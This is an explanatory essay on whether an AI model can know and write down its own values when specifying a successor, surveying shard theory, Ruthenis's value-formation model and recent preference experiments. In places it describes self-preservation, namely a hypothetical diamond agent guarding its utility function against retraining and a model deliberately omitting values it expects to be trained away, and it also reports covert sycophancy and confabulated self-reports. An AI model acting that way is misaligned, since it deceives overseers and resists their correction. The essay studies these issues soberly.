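# Whether an AI system knows its own values well enough to write them down

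## The argument that an agent can write down only the values it can identify

Suppose an AI company asks its current language model to write a document describing what the next model should care about and how it should behave. The company will train the next model on this document. People like working with the current model, so the company asks it to describe its own values so that its successor will share them.

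The model writes several pages about honesty, care for the people it works with, and respect for their decisions. But it leaves out two habits that it does not know it has. It softens its criticism when someone is plainly proud of their work, and it checks whether anyone has a copy of files before deleting them, even if nobody asked it to. The successor may then be blunter, which could be an improvement, but it may also be more careless with other people's files.

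Both habits belong to the model's *operative values*, which are whatever steers its choices across situations, whether or not the model can describe it. The document contains its *stated values*. A *successor* is any later system that an AI builds, trains or configures, including a modified version of itself. A *specification* is a document meant to determine what a successor will value, and to *codify* values is to write them down in a specification.

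Laid out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. The agent learned its values in training, and no text inside it records them.
2. Building a successor, or rewriting itself, gives the agent a reason to state them.
3. It can state only the values it can identify in itself.
4. Its knowledge of itself is incomplete or wrong.
5. So the specification it writes will differ from its operative values.

The conclusion leaves open how large the difference is and whether it does any harm, since the blunter successor might be the better one. Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 1 alone. If no text records the agent's values, the agent may be ignorant of them, but it could still find out what they are. People have no such text either, and they learn a good deal about their own habits by watching themselves or asking their friends. An AI system could also run tests on copies of itself. Step 2 assumes that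 the agent passes its values on by describing them, when it might instead copy its own network or repeat the training that produced it.

### How training produces dispositions that nobody wrote

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to predict what comes next in a text. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights a little to reduce it. A later stage uses reinforcement learning. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and an algorithm changes the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely in similar circumstances.

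Engineers write the scoring rule, but not the behavior that results from it. Suppose human raters prefer accurate and friendly answers, but also give higher scores to answers that agree with them, without noticing it. The algorithm strengthens everything that went into the high-scoring answers, including agreement. The model now has a *learned disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, that no engineer chose or wrote into the code.

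Reading the scoring rule would not reveal the model's values either. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that although OpenAI trained GPT-4 to reduce its prediction errors, reducing them is not GPT-4's goal. To the extent that the model has goals at all, he argued, they are a product of that training.

### Shard theory in outline

Pope is one of the main researchers behind *shard theory*, an account of how learning produces values, first in people and by extension in AI systems. In shard theory, a "value" is any context-dependent influence on decisions, including a weakness for doughnuts.

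Its stock example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The genome supplies a simple circuit that sends a reward signal when a hungry baby tastes sugar. When the baby grabs a pouch and drinks, the signal fires, and the brain strengthens the computations that came just before it, which are roughly "if there is juice in view, reach for it." Later, when the baby can keep in mind parts of the room it cannot see, it turns round, finds juice and drinks, and the brain strengthens the turning round as well. After many such events the baby has a cluster of tendencies that steer it towards juice. That cluster is a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. It steers the baby towards juice rather than towards the reward signal because the brain was using thoughts about juice when the reward arrived.

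Several shards can be active at once, and shard theorists describe them as "bidding" for and against plans. This is a metaphor for influences that add up, since most shards would be no more intelligent than a thermostat. Shard theorists use the dependence on context to explain some odd human behavior. People will ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few will donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away, because they learned to help children mostly face to face. Someone trying to eat less sugar avoids the sweets aisle, which would make no sense for an agent that could just decide not to buy sweets.

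People work out a moral theory in one frame of mind. A new situation then activates some influence that the theory left out, and the theory gives an absurd answer. Nobody can prevent this by going through every possible situation in advance. The model in the opening example faces the same problem when it describes its values, because writing the document is only one context among many. Its habit of checking before it deletes may be entirely inactive while it writes about honesty.

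Shard theory remains speculative. Sympathetic readers have found it hard to derive falsifiable predictions about trained networks from it, and less sympathetic ones have said that its true parts are older ideas under new names. Most of the argument doesn't depend on it. Step 1 requires only that the agent's dispositions come from training rather than from a programmer, as they do in present-day models. Shard theory adds a reason to expect step 4.

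### From many influences to one written goal

An *explicit goal* is a target that a system represents and uses to make choices. A classical chess program, for example, scores positions by a rule and picks the move that leads to the best score. Anyone with the code can find that rule and copy it into another program. An agent like this could easily tell its successor what to value.

The formal version of an explicit goal is a *utility function* *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected *U*, and *U* is the same in every context. In one proposed account of shards in neural networks, each shard *i* instead adds an amount *s*ᵢ(*c*, *a*) to the case for action *a* in context *c*, and the probability of taking *a* is proportional to exp(Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(*c*, *a*)). Most terms are near zero most of the time. To replace this sum with a single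 *U* that fits it, an agent would need to know what its shards would add in contexts it has never encountered.

Some writers nevertheless expect a capable agent to attempt the replacement. The essay *Value Formation* starts from an agent whose simple heuristics secure at least half of the available reward. The environment is too complex for fixed heuristics to suffice, so training also gives the agent a general-purpose planner that can search for ways to reach any goal. The planner needs a goal, but the heuristics supply only reactions, so it has to work out what they were for. On this account, the agent's values are a kind of know-how that the planner cannot inspect directly.

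Another reason is to avoid waste. Shard theorists describe a hypothetical AI whose trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. It becomes a capable planner with one shard for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them. At one point it stops to look at the diamonds nearby and misses its only chance to acquire a hundred others, although it could have fetched the hundred first and looked afterwards. Both shards would have gained from a consistent policy. The agent in the story therefore works out a settlement among its shards, a "values handshake", and ends up with a single fixed utility function. It also wants to protect that function from further training, which could change what it cares about. For such an agent, its own next version is already a successor, so it has the motive that step 2 supposes.

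A reply to the story, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that nothing in it shows why reflection would make the agent settle on maximizing diamonds. Only some of its shards concern diamonds. The story's author answered by pointing to the agent's precautions against value drift and to the handshake. For self-knowledge, though, the handshake looks like the weak spot, because only the shards active at the time take part in it. An influence that is dormant, or that the agent has never noticed, has no part in the settlement, which the agent will afterwards defend against change.

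The diamond story does contain an argument that the agent would know itself fairly well. An agent that learns to predict what it will observe must also predict what it will do. A person who wants pretzels only when they are nearby, but does not know this, will wrongly expect to walk past the bag and out of the house. Errors like this push the agent towards an accurate *self-model*, a set of beliefs about its own dispositions. Pope, by contrast, described GPT-4 on AXRP as much less introspectively aware than a human being, and doubted that deep learning systems in general would end up with a good awareness of how they work. GPT-4 is long out of date, so his example is now weak evidence. The pretzel argument, however, works best for dispositions that show themselves often. A disposition that matters in only one task in a million causes almost no failed predictions, yet it may be exactly the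 one that a successor ought to have.

### Ignorance, missing words and deception

In the opening example, the model did not know that it softens its criticism of proud people. The habit could also be missing from the document for two other reasons. The model might know about the habit, in the sense that it could predict when it would go easy on someone, but lack the words to describe the pattern accurately. "Be gentle with proud people" may cover too many cases, and "be tactful" far too many. Or the model might know the habit, be able to describe it, and leave it out on purpose, perhaps because it expects the company to train the habit away.

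These problems need very different remedies. A model that lacks the words to describe its values could give examples instead. A company needs monitoring and lie detection to deal with a model that misreports its values on purpose. Neither remedy helps much with a model that doesn't know its own disposition, because it has no examples to give and isn't hiding anything.

An observer can easily mistake a system's ignorance about itself for deception, because a system that doesn't know the answer usually gives one anyway. It may *confabulate*, which means giving a plausible, sincere-sounding account of itself that isn't based on what actually caused its behavior. A false self-description is therefore not enough to show that the model lied.

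The sections that follow are about an agent's ignorance of its own values. The next two deal with step 1 and cover what could count as a model's own values and why learned values might be hidden from the agent that has them. Most of the experiments bear on step 4. Some researchers have trained dispositions into models and found that the models could describe them, which counts against step 4 unless the accurate descriptions come from something other than introspection. Other researchers have collected what models say about themselves when asked, and the reasons models invent for their choices. Work on reading dispositions from the weights belongs to step 3, because an agent might use instruments to identify values it cannot find by introspection. Step 5 covers how a faulty or flattering self-description would affect a successor. Step 2 comes last, with the question of whether building a successor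 requires written values at all.

### How much of the work models already do

Models already do a good part of the work of building their successors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to Soni (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models studied how the work was done and rated how automated it was, so the estimate depends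 on models' judgments of work that models took part in.

An outside assessment supports this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and they tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be as low as 1.1 times or as high as 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

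The work people have kept for themselves is mostly choosing goals. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes Claude as able to match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but well behind them in judging which goals to pursue. Deciding what a successor should value is a choice of goals, so for now people still do it. The essay suggests this may change, because judgment about what is worth pursuing may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire.

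## What counts as a model's own values

The claim that a model doesn't know its own values, or describes them wrongly, assumes that it has some, and "values" could mean several things here.

Suppose a model scores short stories out of ten. It gives them an average of eight when users say they wrote them, but five when users say a stranger wrote the same stories. Yet whenever someone asks about flattery, the model replies that flattery is wrong because false praise can waste years of a writer's time, and that it would never offer any.

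The simplest approach is to count what this model does and treat its *rates of behavior* across situations as its values. On this view, it values pleasing authors because it adds three points for them, and its self-description is false. A big advantage of this approach is that outsiders can check the rates. But rates don't show why the model behaves as it does. It may just be a poor judge of fiction that treats "I wrote this" as evidence of quality, since people mostly share work they are proud of. If so, it would stop adding points if it learned to read better, whereas a model that wanted to please authors would only get better at pleasing them. Rates also depend on which cases are counted. If the model inflates 90% of the scores it gives to authors, but authors are only 2% of its users, "I rarely flatter" is true of its work as a whole even though it flatters nearly every author.

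A *preference ordering* is more ambitious. Researchers offer the model many pairs of options, record its choices, and look for one ranking that fits them all. Such a ranking would show how much honesty the model gives up to spare someone's feelings, even in cases that nobody tested. For the flatterer, though, the result may depend on the kind of option. If it had to choose between a description of an author hearing an unwelcome truth and one of an author hearing a comforting lie, it would probably pick the truth, because the question is so close to asking what it thinks of flattery. If it had to score real stories, it might keep flattering. The researchers also supply the options, whereas in ordinary work the model has to think of them itself, and a habitual flatterer may never consider saying "this story is dull."

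A model's values could also be the *internal causes* of its choices, meaning the representations in the network that produce them. A researcher could look for activity that tracks whether the author is present, suppress it, and see whether the score falls. This might distinguish the model that inflates its score to please the author from the one that can't judge fiction.

Finally, *reflective endorsement* refers to what the model would stand by after seeing the evidence about its conduct and thinking it over. The flatterer might disapprove of its scores once it saw them. Flattery would then be a fault rather than a value, as smoking is for someone who wants to quit. But the model might also decide that beginners need encouragement more than they need accurate scores, and defend the extra three points.

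"I don't flatter" is false about the model's conduct but may still be roughly true about what it endorses. *Operative values* refers most directly to the internal causes of behavior, and rates of behavior are the main evidence for them. Operative values are the right standard for the argument about successors, because the people who enjoyed working with the old model enjoyed its conduct. *Stated values* also matter, because condemning flattery is itself something the model does. If the company has the model grade a successor's answers, that condemnation may well be what shapes the grades.

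### Fitting a utility function to choices

Researchers can test whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two situations they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The pairs came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, since order can sway the answer, and used the responses to estimate the probability of each choice.

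They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), so that the same agent can choose differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the agent picks the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the recorded choices. If the choices are a jumble, no set of numbers will fit them well, so the quality of the fit measures how coherent they are.

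The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also did better on a more direct test, which looks for cycles, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, could predict the utilities of large models almost as well as the fitted numbers did. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

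Models' choices are more coherent than random parroting would produce, so there does seem to be something for a self-description to get right or wrong. GPT-4o, for example, chose as if it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked outright. But these choices were answers to hypothetical questions and affected no one, which makes them closer to stated values than the word "utility" suggests. A model that only flatters its users could also produce a coherent ranking, with honesty near the top.

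### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made twenty models from ten developers perform the tasks they chose. The models picked between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work, and then had to start on the one they had picked. (The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or word fragments, to save money, but the models didn't know that they would.)

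Wang and colleagues found that all twenty models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a habit they call "covert sycophancy." The effect was about 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would pick the uncomfortable question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. A model with this habit could condemn flattery and hardly ever flatter anyone, because it avoids conversations where it would have to choose between flattery and honesty. Counting flattering answers would not reveal the habit, and the model might easily be unaware of it too.

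The models also disliked tedium. They tended to choose the shorter of two jobs more often when the work was repetitive, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the repetitive and creative jobs required the same amount of output. The difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody trained the models to have this aversion, since developers want them to do boring work. But the researchers couldn't tell where it came from, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training. A model describing its values for a successor would probably think of honesty and care well before its dislike of tedious work.

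The coherence result held up only in part. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices among questions, as in *Utility Engineering*. But some models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks. The labels are also weak evidence, because the models themselves judged which questions had uncomfortable answers and agreed only moderately. The aversion could therefore be to something that accompanies unwelcome truths. It doesn't seem to be a general dislike of emotional subjects, because the models preferred questions in a distressed tone.

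### Rewording and changed contexts

A model's choices mostly stay the same when someone rephrases the question. If they flipped, the ranking would be an artifact of the wording. *Utility Engineering* found the rankings robust to changes of phrasing and even of language. In the clinical dilemmas of *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrases that changed between 20% and 100% of the words in a value-laden phrase flipped fewer than 9% of decisions on average. Repeating the identical question flipped 3%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Reversing the ethical content of the case flipped far more decisions.

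A model's choices change much more when its task changes than when the prompt is reworded. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kind of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The models could reason for several hundred words before choosing. In one experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Changing the task significantly shifted Llama-3.3-70B's ranking in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the output's randomness setting.

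In another experiment, the researchers fitted utilities to 50 outcomes separately for each context. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rate between a typical pair of outcomes was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another. (The most extreme ratios probably mean little, since dividing by a utility close to zero can produce almost any number.) When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Estimates of how strongly that model would protect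 its values from retraining could therefore differ greatly depending on the assignment.

Asking with no task doesn't solve this, because a blank prompt is also a context, as is a request to describe one's values. Trhlik and colleagues found that models given the bare question reasoned in a distinct style, formal and heavily hedged, and that their choices often differed more from those made in the other contexts than those differed from each other. Wang and colleagues let models do whatever they liked, and what the models did also varied with the setting. When they could only write, the models converged, and 84% of their essays were contemplative. When they had a computer and web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

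The models' values may not have changed with the task. A ghostwriter who drafts a video script for a client chooses what suits the client without changing their own opinions. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a shift in a model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. If the models were acting like ghostwriters, some of the instability comes from a single stable disposition to write what fits the job. That would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models, was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, even though coherence within one context tends to rise with capability. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and all are well behind the current frontier.

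### The model and the character it plays

The ghostwriter comparison assumes that a model has an identity of its own, separate from the characters it writes. A language model can write as almost anyone, and a chatbot's usual manner is itself a character, the helpful Assistant, which later training has made the default. The model and this character may have different values, and when someone asks the chatbot to describe its values, the answer comes from the character.

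Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the internal causes of models' choices and compared them across characters. They had two models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the network's activity. The probe identifies a direction in that activity, which they call a preference vector. When they told a model that it adores cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose and the model became more likely to choose them.

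In Gemma-3-27B, the vector also controlled choices. When the researchers added it to the activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, the chance that the model would choose the boosted task rose from about 1% to 99% across the range of steering strengths. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices even better, but steering along its direction had no comparable effect. A direction can evidently predict choices without causing them, so a good probe doesn't prove that researchers have found the model's values.

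Gilg and colleagues then instructed Gemma to play an evil character. Their probe, trained on the Assistant's choices, had scored harmful tasks well below benign ones, but now it scored them higher. It also predicted the evil character's preferences to some extent (a correlation of 0.24), even though those preferences ran slightly opposite to the Assistant's (−0.15). The characters seem to share some machinery for marking an option as good but differ in which options they mark. This would limit the vector's usefulness to someone writing a specification. It shows that the network currently rates a task highly, but a successor would need to know what about the task leads to that rating.

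Some researchers picture all of a model's characters as masks worn by a single hidden agent with its own preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the characters shared and found no clear signs of any. But their evidence comes mostly from characters that a prompt can produce. When they used a version of Qwen with a sadistic character trained into its weights, a probe trained on the Assistant gave essentially no information about the sadist's preferences.

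The flatterer might also be two characters, an encouraging writing coach who scores the stories and a stern ethicist who answers questions about flattery. Each could describe itself accurately, but a reader who took "I" to mean the whole network would be mistaken. Similarly, a specification written by the Assistant could be right about the Assistant and leave out how easily the network slips into another role. For many purposes the company wants to reproduce the Assistant, but it would also want to know about those slips.

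### Values with no single true form

Some shard theorists reply, more radically, that a value such as honesty has no single true form, in people or in AI systems, because shards depend on context. In their view, honesty has a range of versions, and introspection at a given moment samples one of them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, credits Pope and Alex Turner with the theory.

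On this view, people can examine their values well and still get different answers each time. The flatterer's condemnation of flattery need not be a mistake either, since it is a genuine sample from the spread of the flatterer's answers. A successor shares its predecessor's values if their spreads of answers overlap a good deal, even if they don't match exactly.

But a bell curve also has a mean and a width, and people can be badly wrong about both, even though no single number drawn from it is the true one. When a model says "I dislike flattery" to report how things look to it right now, the statement may be beyond criticism. "I would never flatter you" is a claim about the whole curve, and the story scores show that it is false. A specification is full of claims like this because it is supposed to say what a successor should do in situations that its author isn't currently in.

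Sampling also works only if the samples are representative. If the flatterer is asked about flattery a thousand times, it will condemn it every time, because the question keeps activating the same version. To learn about the other versions, the model would have to be in the situations that bring them out, or see records of what it did there. Limited self-knowledge is therefore still an obstacle if the shard theorists are right, but what the model doesn't know is a distribution rather than a hidden fact.

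Even if the model knew its rate of flattery *p*(*c*) in every context *c*, it would still have to decide what to write. It could list every context, but the list would be enormous and would have no entry for new situations. It could write down an average, Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*), but it would have to choose the weights *w*(*c*). Weighting by how often each context occurs makes the model look honest, because it flatters authors and few of its users are authors. Weighting by how much harm a false answer would do makes it look much worse. The model could also write down only the version of its values that condemns flattery, which many people would prefer. That would be a decision about what the successor ought to value, and presenting it as a report of what the model values now would be misleading.

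Letting a model consider all its versions and keep what it endorses may not settle which values are its own. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) describes a similar difficulty for humans, whose parts want different things. "What the person wants" could mean what each part wants, the compromise the parts actually reach, or the compromise they would reach under a better procedure. Appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences doesn't remove the conflict, because those preferences can conflict too, and there may be many stable outcomes, possibly infinitely many.

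In the comments on the essay, Charlie Steiner was not troubled by this. Steiner argued that many of the resting points are good, and that a reasoning process people can trust by their own standards will end up somewhere fine. Jan_Kulveit replied that the danger is in starting a process that nobody understands. One might expect people deliberating in a box for thousands of years to reach something reasonable, but Jan_Kulveit did not trust a process in which a line of increasingly powerful GPT models each deliberated for a similar length of time about how to train the next.

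## Why learned values could be hidden from the agent that has them

Even thousands of years of deliberation won't help an agent that cannot observe the dispositions it is deliberating about. *Value Formation*, a November 2022 essay by Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), describes how an agent could be unable to observe dispositions inside itself. The essay offers a theoretical model without experiments, and Ruthenis means it to apply to people as well as AI systems.

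### What the planner can read

The agent in the model has three parts. One is a world-model, an explicit picture of the world made of concepts and the causal links between them. The essay *Convergence Towards World Models* argues that we should expect one because a system that doesn't know which features of its environment matter for its success does best by learning about as many as it can.

The second part is the collection of heuristics, each of which takes a small piece of the world-model as input and outputs a recommended action with a certain strength. When two recommendations conflict, the agent compares their strengths through a shared channel. The strengths have no common scale, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength ranges from 30 to 500.

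The third part is the planner, which can search for ways to reach any goal. Ruthenis calls it general-purpose search. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) had already discussed why trained systems might contain one.

The planner can use anything in the world-model, but the heuristics are not part of it. For example, training strengthened the language model's habit of checking for a copy before it deletes a file, because the habit led to better scores. But the world-model need not include the fact that the agent has this habit or that checking prevents losses. When a deletion comes up, the planner gets only an inclination to look for a copy.

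Ruthenis gave a human example in the comments on the essay. Someone camping in a forest hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly on guard, without knowing why. That reaction is know-how. If the camper works out that such sounds can mean a predator, the know-how becomes explicit knowledge, which is much more flexible. The camper can now avoid pitching the tent beside a waterfall that would mask the sounds, and can warn a child who has never learned the reaction. With only the reaction, the camper would have to imagine the night vividly enough to trigger it, and might not think to do so. Similarly, an agent writing a specification of its values can include a value only if it has worked out what that value is.

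### Why training would leave the heuristics unreadable

Training improves a network in small steps, and each step has to raise the score right away. Coordinating heuristics that would otherwise work against each other raises the score, so training favors a shared channel that lets them coordinate. But a heuristic that came with a description of its own purpose would score no better than the same heuristic without one.

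This changes somewhat once the planner exists, because the planner could make good use of the know-how. Training could then rewrite the heuristics in a readable form one by one, over many steps, or it could make the planner better at working out what heuristics do, which helps with all of them at once. Ruthenis expects the second because it is probably faster.

Training probably wouldn't skip the heuristics and give the planner the reward itself as a target, although it could in principle. The agent may have no concept of what training rewards, just as Stone Age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. Even if it had the concept, ignoring its heuristics would discard the knowledge stored in them and lower its score, so a process that takes only steps that improve the score wouldn't make that change.

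One commenter objected that a network might still learn about its heuristics. If training rewards it for predicting its future observations and some of its own internal activity, it will learn to predict when its heuristics activate. For example, it will expect to stop and stare at the doughnuts even though it planned to walk straight out of the shop. This goes further than the pretzel argument because the network would predict its internal states as well as its conduct. Ruthenis replied that the heuristics would be no more legible than before, because a separate process would have modeled them from the outside by observing what they do.

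For writing a specification, the objection is partly right. An agent that can predict it will stop at the doughnuts knows something true about itself, and it could give a successor a long list of such predictions as examples. But the prediction doesn't show whether the agent stops for the sugar or the smell, so it gives little guidance about a shop that sells pies. The ability to predict may itself be know-how that the agent can't put into words. The objection also depends on how the network is trained. Language models are ordinarily trained to predict text, and not directly to predict their own internal activity.

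The same commenter argued that heuristics would share much of their format. They all read the same world-model and recommend actions, and if training favors simple networks, five heuristics won't each have their own way of computing whether the other side of a room is reachable. Ruthenis agreed, but said that the shared format covers only inputs and outputs, and that no part of a heuristic would show what it is for.

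### Working backwards from reactions to goals

The planner therefore has to reverse-engineer the heuristics. It can keep statistics on when each one activates, which ones activate together and which suppress each other. It can also set up a hypothetical situation in the world-model, note which heuristics respond, and work out what would happen if it obeyed them. Ruthenis compares this to how people use thought experiments to probe their moral intuitions.

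*Value Formation* uses chess as an example. The methods for playing chess well are the same whatever a player's reasons for playing, so a heuristic for chess will refer only to chess.

Suppose a company trains an agent to play online against paying customers and rewards it according to how highly they rate each game. Most customers during training are keen players who enjoy a hard fight. Strong play therefore raises the ratings, although the customer's mood and internet connection affect them too. Training gives the agent heuristics that look at the board and recommend strong moves. (The essay speaks of a single heuristic for chess, but Ruthenis agreed in the comments that there would be many, so the planner must also discover that they belong together.)

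The planner now tries to find out what these heuristics are for. They respond to positions on the board but not to anything about the customer. When the planner imagines a customer who is delighted to be winning, the heuristics still favor a comeback. Following them nearly always leads to a win but only sometimes to a high rating. The planner concludes that their goal is to win.

In the essay's notation, someone who knows the agent's history would describe a heuristic as

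(*E* → *A*) → *U*,

where *E* is the environment, *A* the action and *U* the reward. Taking this action in this situation tends to raise the reward. From the inside, the best summary is

(*M* → *A*) → *P*,

where *M* is the world-model and *P* is a proxy, a goal that went along with reward during training. The proxy is a pair ⟨*x*, *d*⟩, made up of a concept *x* in the world-model and the value *d* that the heuristic tries to give it. Here *x* is the result of the game and *d* is a win. The company rewarded ratings and the planner has recovered winning. If the company later offers the service to nervous eight-year-olds, the agent will beat them in a dozen moves and its ratings will collapse.

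Yet the agent is right about itself. Its heuristics do steer towards winning, so winning is its operative value, and a specification that gave a successor the goal of winning would pass this value on accurately. The planner would be wrong only if it thought winning was what the company wanted.

The planner can also be wrong about what its heuristics are for. If strong play led to short games in every case it looked at, it might conclude that their goal was to finish quickly. To discover the mistake, it would have to find or imagine a position where the only way to win is slow. Some other goal will always fit the cases it has examined, and it has no independent record of the heuristics' goals to check its answer against. People have the same problem when they explain their own choices, and they often name the wrong reasons.

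The planner may also mistake a skill for a value. *Value Formation* tentatively concludes that a heuristic for folding blankets is a value, but one so weak that it hardly counts. An agent with hundreds of chess heuristics could reasonably infer that it values winning at chess, even if it is merely good at chess and would be happy never to play again. The statistics on when its heuristics activate look the same in either case.

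### Compiling the inferred goals

By now the planner has a long list of goals, which is slow to consult and full of conflicts. *Value Formation* predicts that the planner will compile them into a few general goals, or even a single one.

If several goals seem to serve the same purpose, the planner replaces them with that purpose. Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up rich and fond of expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that he values status, and would then happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. The new goal is about as strong as the old ones combined, and the old ones no longer matter in themselves.

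Other goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma, have no common purpose, so the planner keeps both and trades them off. If *D*ᵢ is the strength of heuristic *i*'s influence when its target isn't met, the planner can look for the plan that minimizes the expected total Σᵢ *D*ᵢ. The commenter who raised the doughnuts doubted this step, because a heuristic's influence need not grow as the world gets further from its target. Ruthenis answered that the argument requires only some preference for certain states over others. Even so, these strengths are a questionable basis for trade-offs, because they depend on how much influence training happened to give each heuristic, and an agent might not endorse that on reflection.

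The result also depends on the order in which the planner compiles its goals. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but lives where spiders are rare, may conclude "I like spiders." After moving to a country full of spiders, they discover a strong urge to run away when they see one. They may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it contradicts what they believe about themselves. If they had noticed all three reactions at once, they might have concluded only that spiders are neat but frightening.

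Some heuristics interfere as the planner compiles them into values, for instance by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. These heuristics influence the result more than their strength alone would allow. The planner may also take a shortcut and adopt a ready-made philosophy instead of studying its own heuristics. Ruthenis concludes that the compiled values may have little to do with the agent's original heuristics. A language model could easily take this shortcut because its training text is full of moral philosophies.

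AI systems may not compile their values at all. The essay *Value systematization* points out that people like to systematize their morals but rarely feel the need to do the same with their taste in food, and suggests that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do. An agent that never compiled its values would avoid the errors of compiling, but it would also have no tidy goal to write down.

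### Whether there is a separate planner

In a debate with Ruthenis a few weeks after the essay appeared, another critic rejected the division into planner and heuristics. The critic held that a network plans by feeding its outputs back in as inputs, as GPT models do when they write one word after another, and that the same circuits react to a situation and plan for it.

Ruthenis and a critic disagreed about a person who hates spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. Ruthenis argued that someone who never pictures the house in detail won't think of spiders, so the aversion won't activate until they encounter one. Someone who knows explicitly that they hate spiders can check every plan for them in advance. The critic replied that the check would achieve nothing by itself, because an agent with no aversion would note that the plan involves spiders and carry on. In both cases, the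 critic argued, the aversion is what makes the person avoid spiders, and it activates whenever the person thinks of spiders, whether by seeing, remembering or imagining them.

If the critic is right, no planner is separate from the rest of the mind, and imagining a situation is a better way for the agent to learn about its values, because it activates the actual disposition. But the agent still has to think of the right situation, and it may not do so while writing about its values. The circuits the critic describes also contain no account of their own purpose, since each one only learns to activate at the right time. An agent could therefore be ignorant of its values without having a separate planner, although Ruthenis's explanation of that ignorance requires one.

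Ruthenis admitted assuming the separation "fairly strongly." Ruthenis's reasons were a theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the argument that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and a personal impression that urges are harder to read than thoughts about them. None of these is evidence about neural networks in particular.

### Whether superintelligence would remove the difficulty

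The two also disagreed about how long the difficulty would last. The critic expected AI systems to have complex values that depend on context, and thought that extracting a precise utility function safe enough to give a powerful optimizer would be difficult and dangerous for them, though probably less so than for people. Both called such an optimizer a "wrapper-mind," meaning an agent with one fixed goal that all its other abilities serve. The term appears in the title of nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

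Ruthenis agreed that early agents would struggle to work out their values, roughly as people do. But Ruthenis thought a strongly superintelligent agent would find this fairly trivial, and would then have no reason not to become a wrapper-mind if that made it more effective.

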